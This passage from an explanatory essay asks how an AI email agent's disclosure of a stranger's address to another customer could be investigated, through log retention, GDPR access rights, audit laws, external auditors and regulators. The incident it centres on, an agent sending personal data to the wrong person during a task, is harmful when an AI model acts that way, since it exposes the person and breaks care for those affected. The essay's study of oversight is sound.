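Restricted access keeps the most evidence and is probably the best choice while complaints are likely. After that, the company could delete the text and keep the times, tool names, approvals and hashes for longer. An auditor who arrived after the deletion could still check the approval policy, but could not judge whether the email identified anyone.

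### What the affected person can ask for

Data protection law also gives people access to some of the record. Under the GDPR, the stranger can ask the company for a copy of her personal data, its source, and who received it. If the company still has the record, the answer should show that the outside service supplied her address and that the agent emailed it to another customer. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can also learn when and why someone consulted their data. They generally can't learn which employees did so unless they need the names to exercise their rights effectively.

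She would get only information about herself, so the reply wouldn't include the system prompt or the policy check. The company normally has a month to answer, and a provider's 30-day log may be gone by then. She also has to suspect that something happened before she would ask. The company must tell her about the disclosure if it is likely to put her at high risk, but for a single address it might reasonably conclude that the risk is low.

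### Audits of companies and audits of events

Several new audit rules concern companies' procedures, so they apply to the email only indirectly. Illinois's SB 315 deals with annual audits of large AI developers. Such an audit could check whether a developer has an incident procedure and follows it, but it would examine a particular agent run only if the auditor selected that run. The email agent's operator is also unlikely to be a large AI developer. California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. A register can help companies find an auditor and help the public complain about a bad one, but being on it doesn't give an auditor access to anyone's logs.

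The EU's checks before a product goes on sale are similarly limited because they take place before the run that someone later complains about. Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies, independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems by examining their documentation and development procedures. Biometric systems may need such an assessment, but providers assess most other stand-alone high-risk systems themselves. A good assessment still makes useful logs more likely.

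Internal auditors usually have the best access to a company's records, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't regard them as independent and rarely see their results. External auditors are more credible, but without legal powers they depend on what the company chooses to provide. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's transcripts by invitation and on terms OpenAI had agreed to.

Even a thorough audit can change nothing. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues examined audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, civil society groups and consultants, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. In Bovens's terms, the others lacked a forum that could make the company respond.

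Two years later, public authorities are at least asking for evidence about the largest incidents. The Next Web reports that 15 American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face intrusion, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. The instruction to preserve documents may prove as useful as the subpoena, because routine deletion removes records quickly. Attorneys general are unlikely to take these steps for minor incidents, such as a single misdirected email.

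If the company is in the EU, the data protection authority is probably the most powerful forum for a complaint about the email. It can fine the company and order it to hand over all the information needed for an investigation. The company must also document every personal data breach, its effects and its response, even when the breach is too minor to report. The stranger can complain to the authority without first proving how the agent got her address, but the authority can't recover a transcript that nobody kept.
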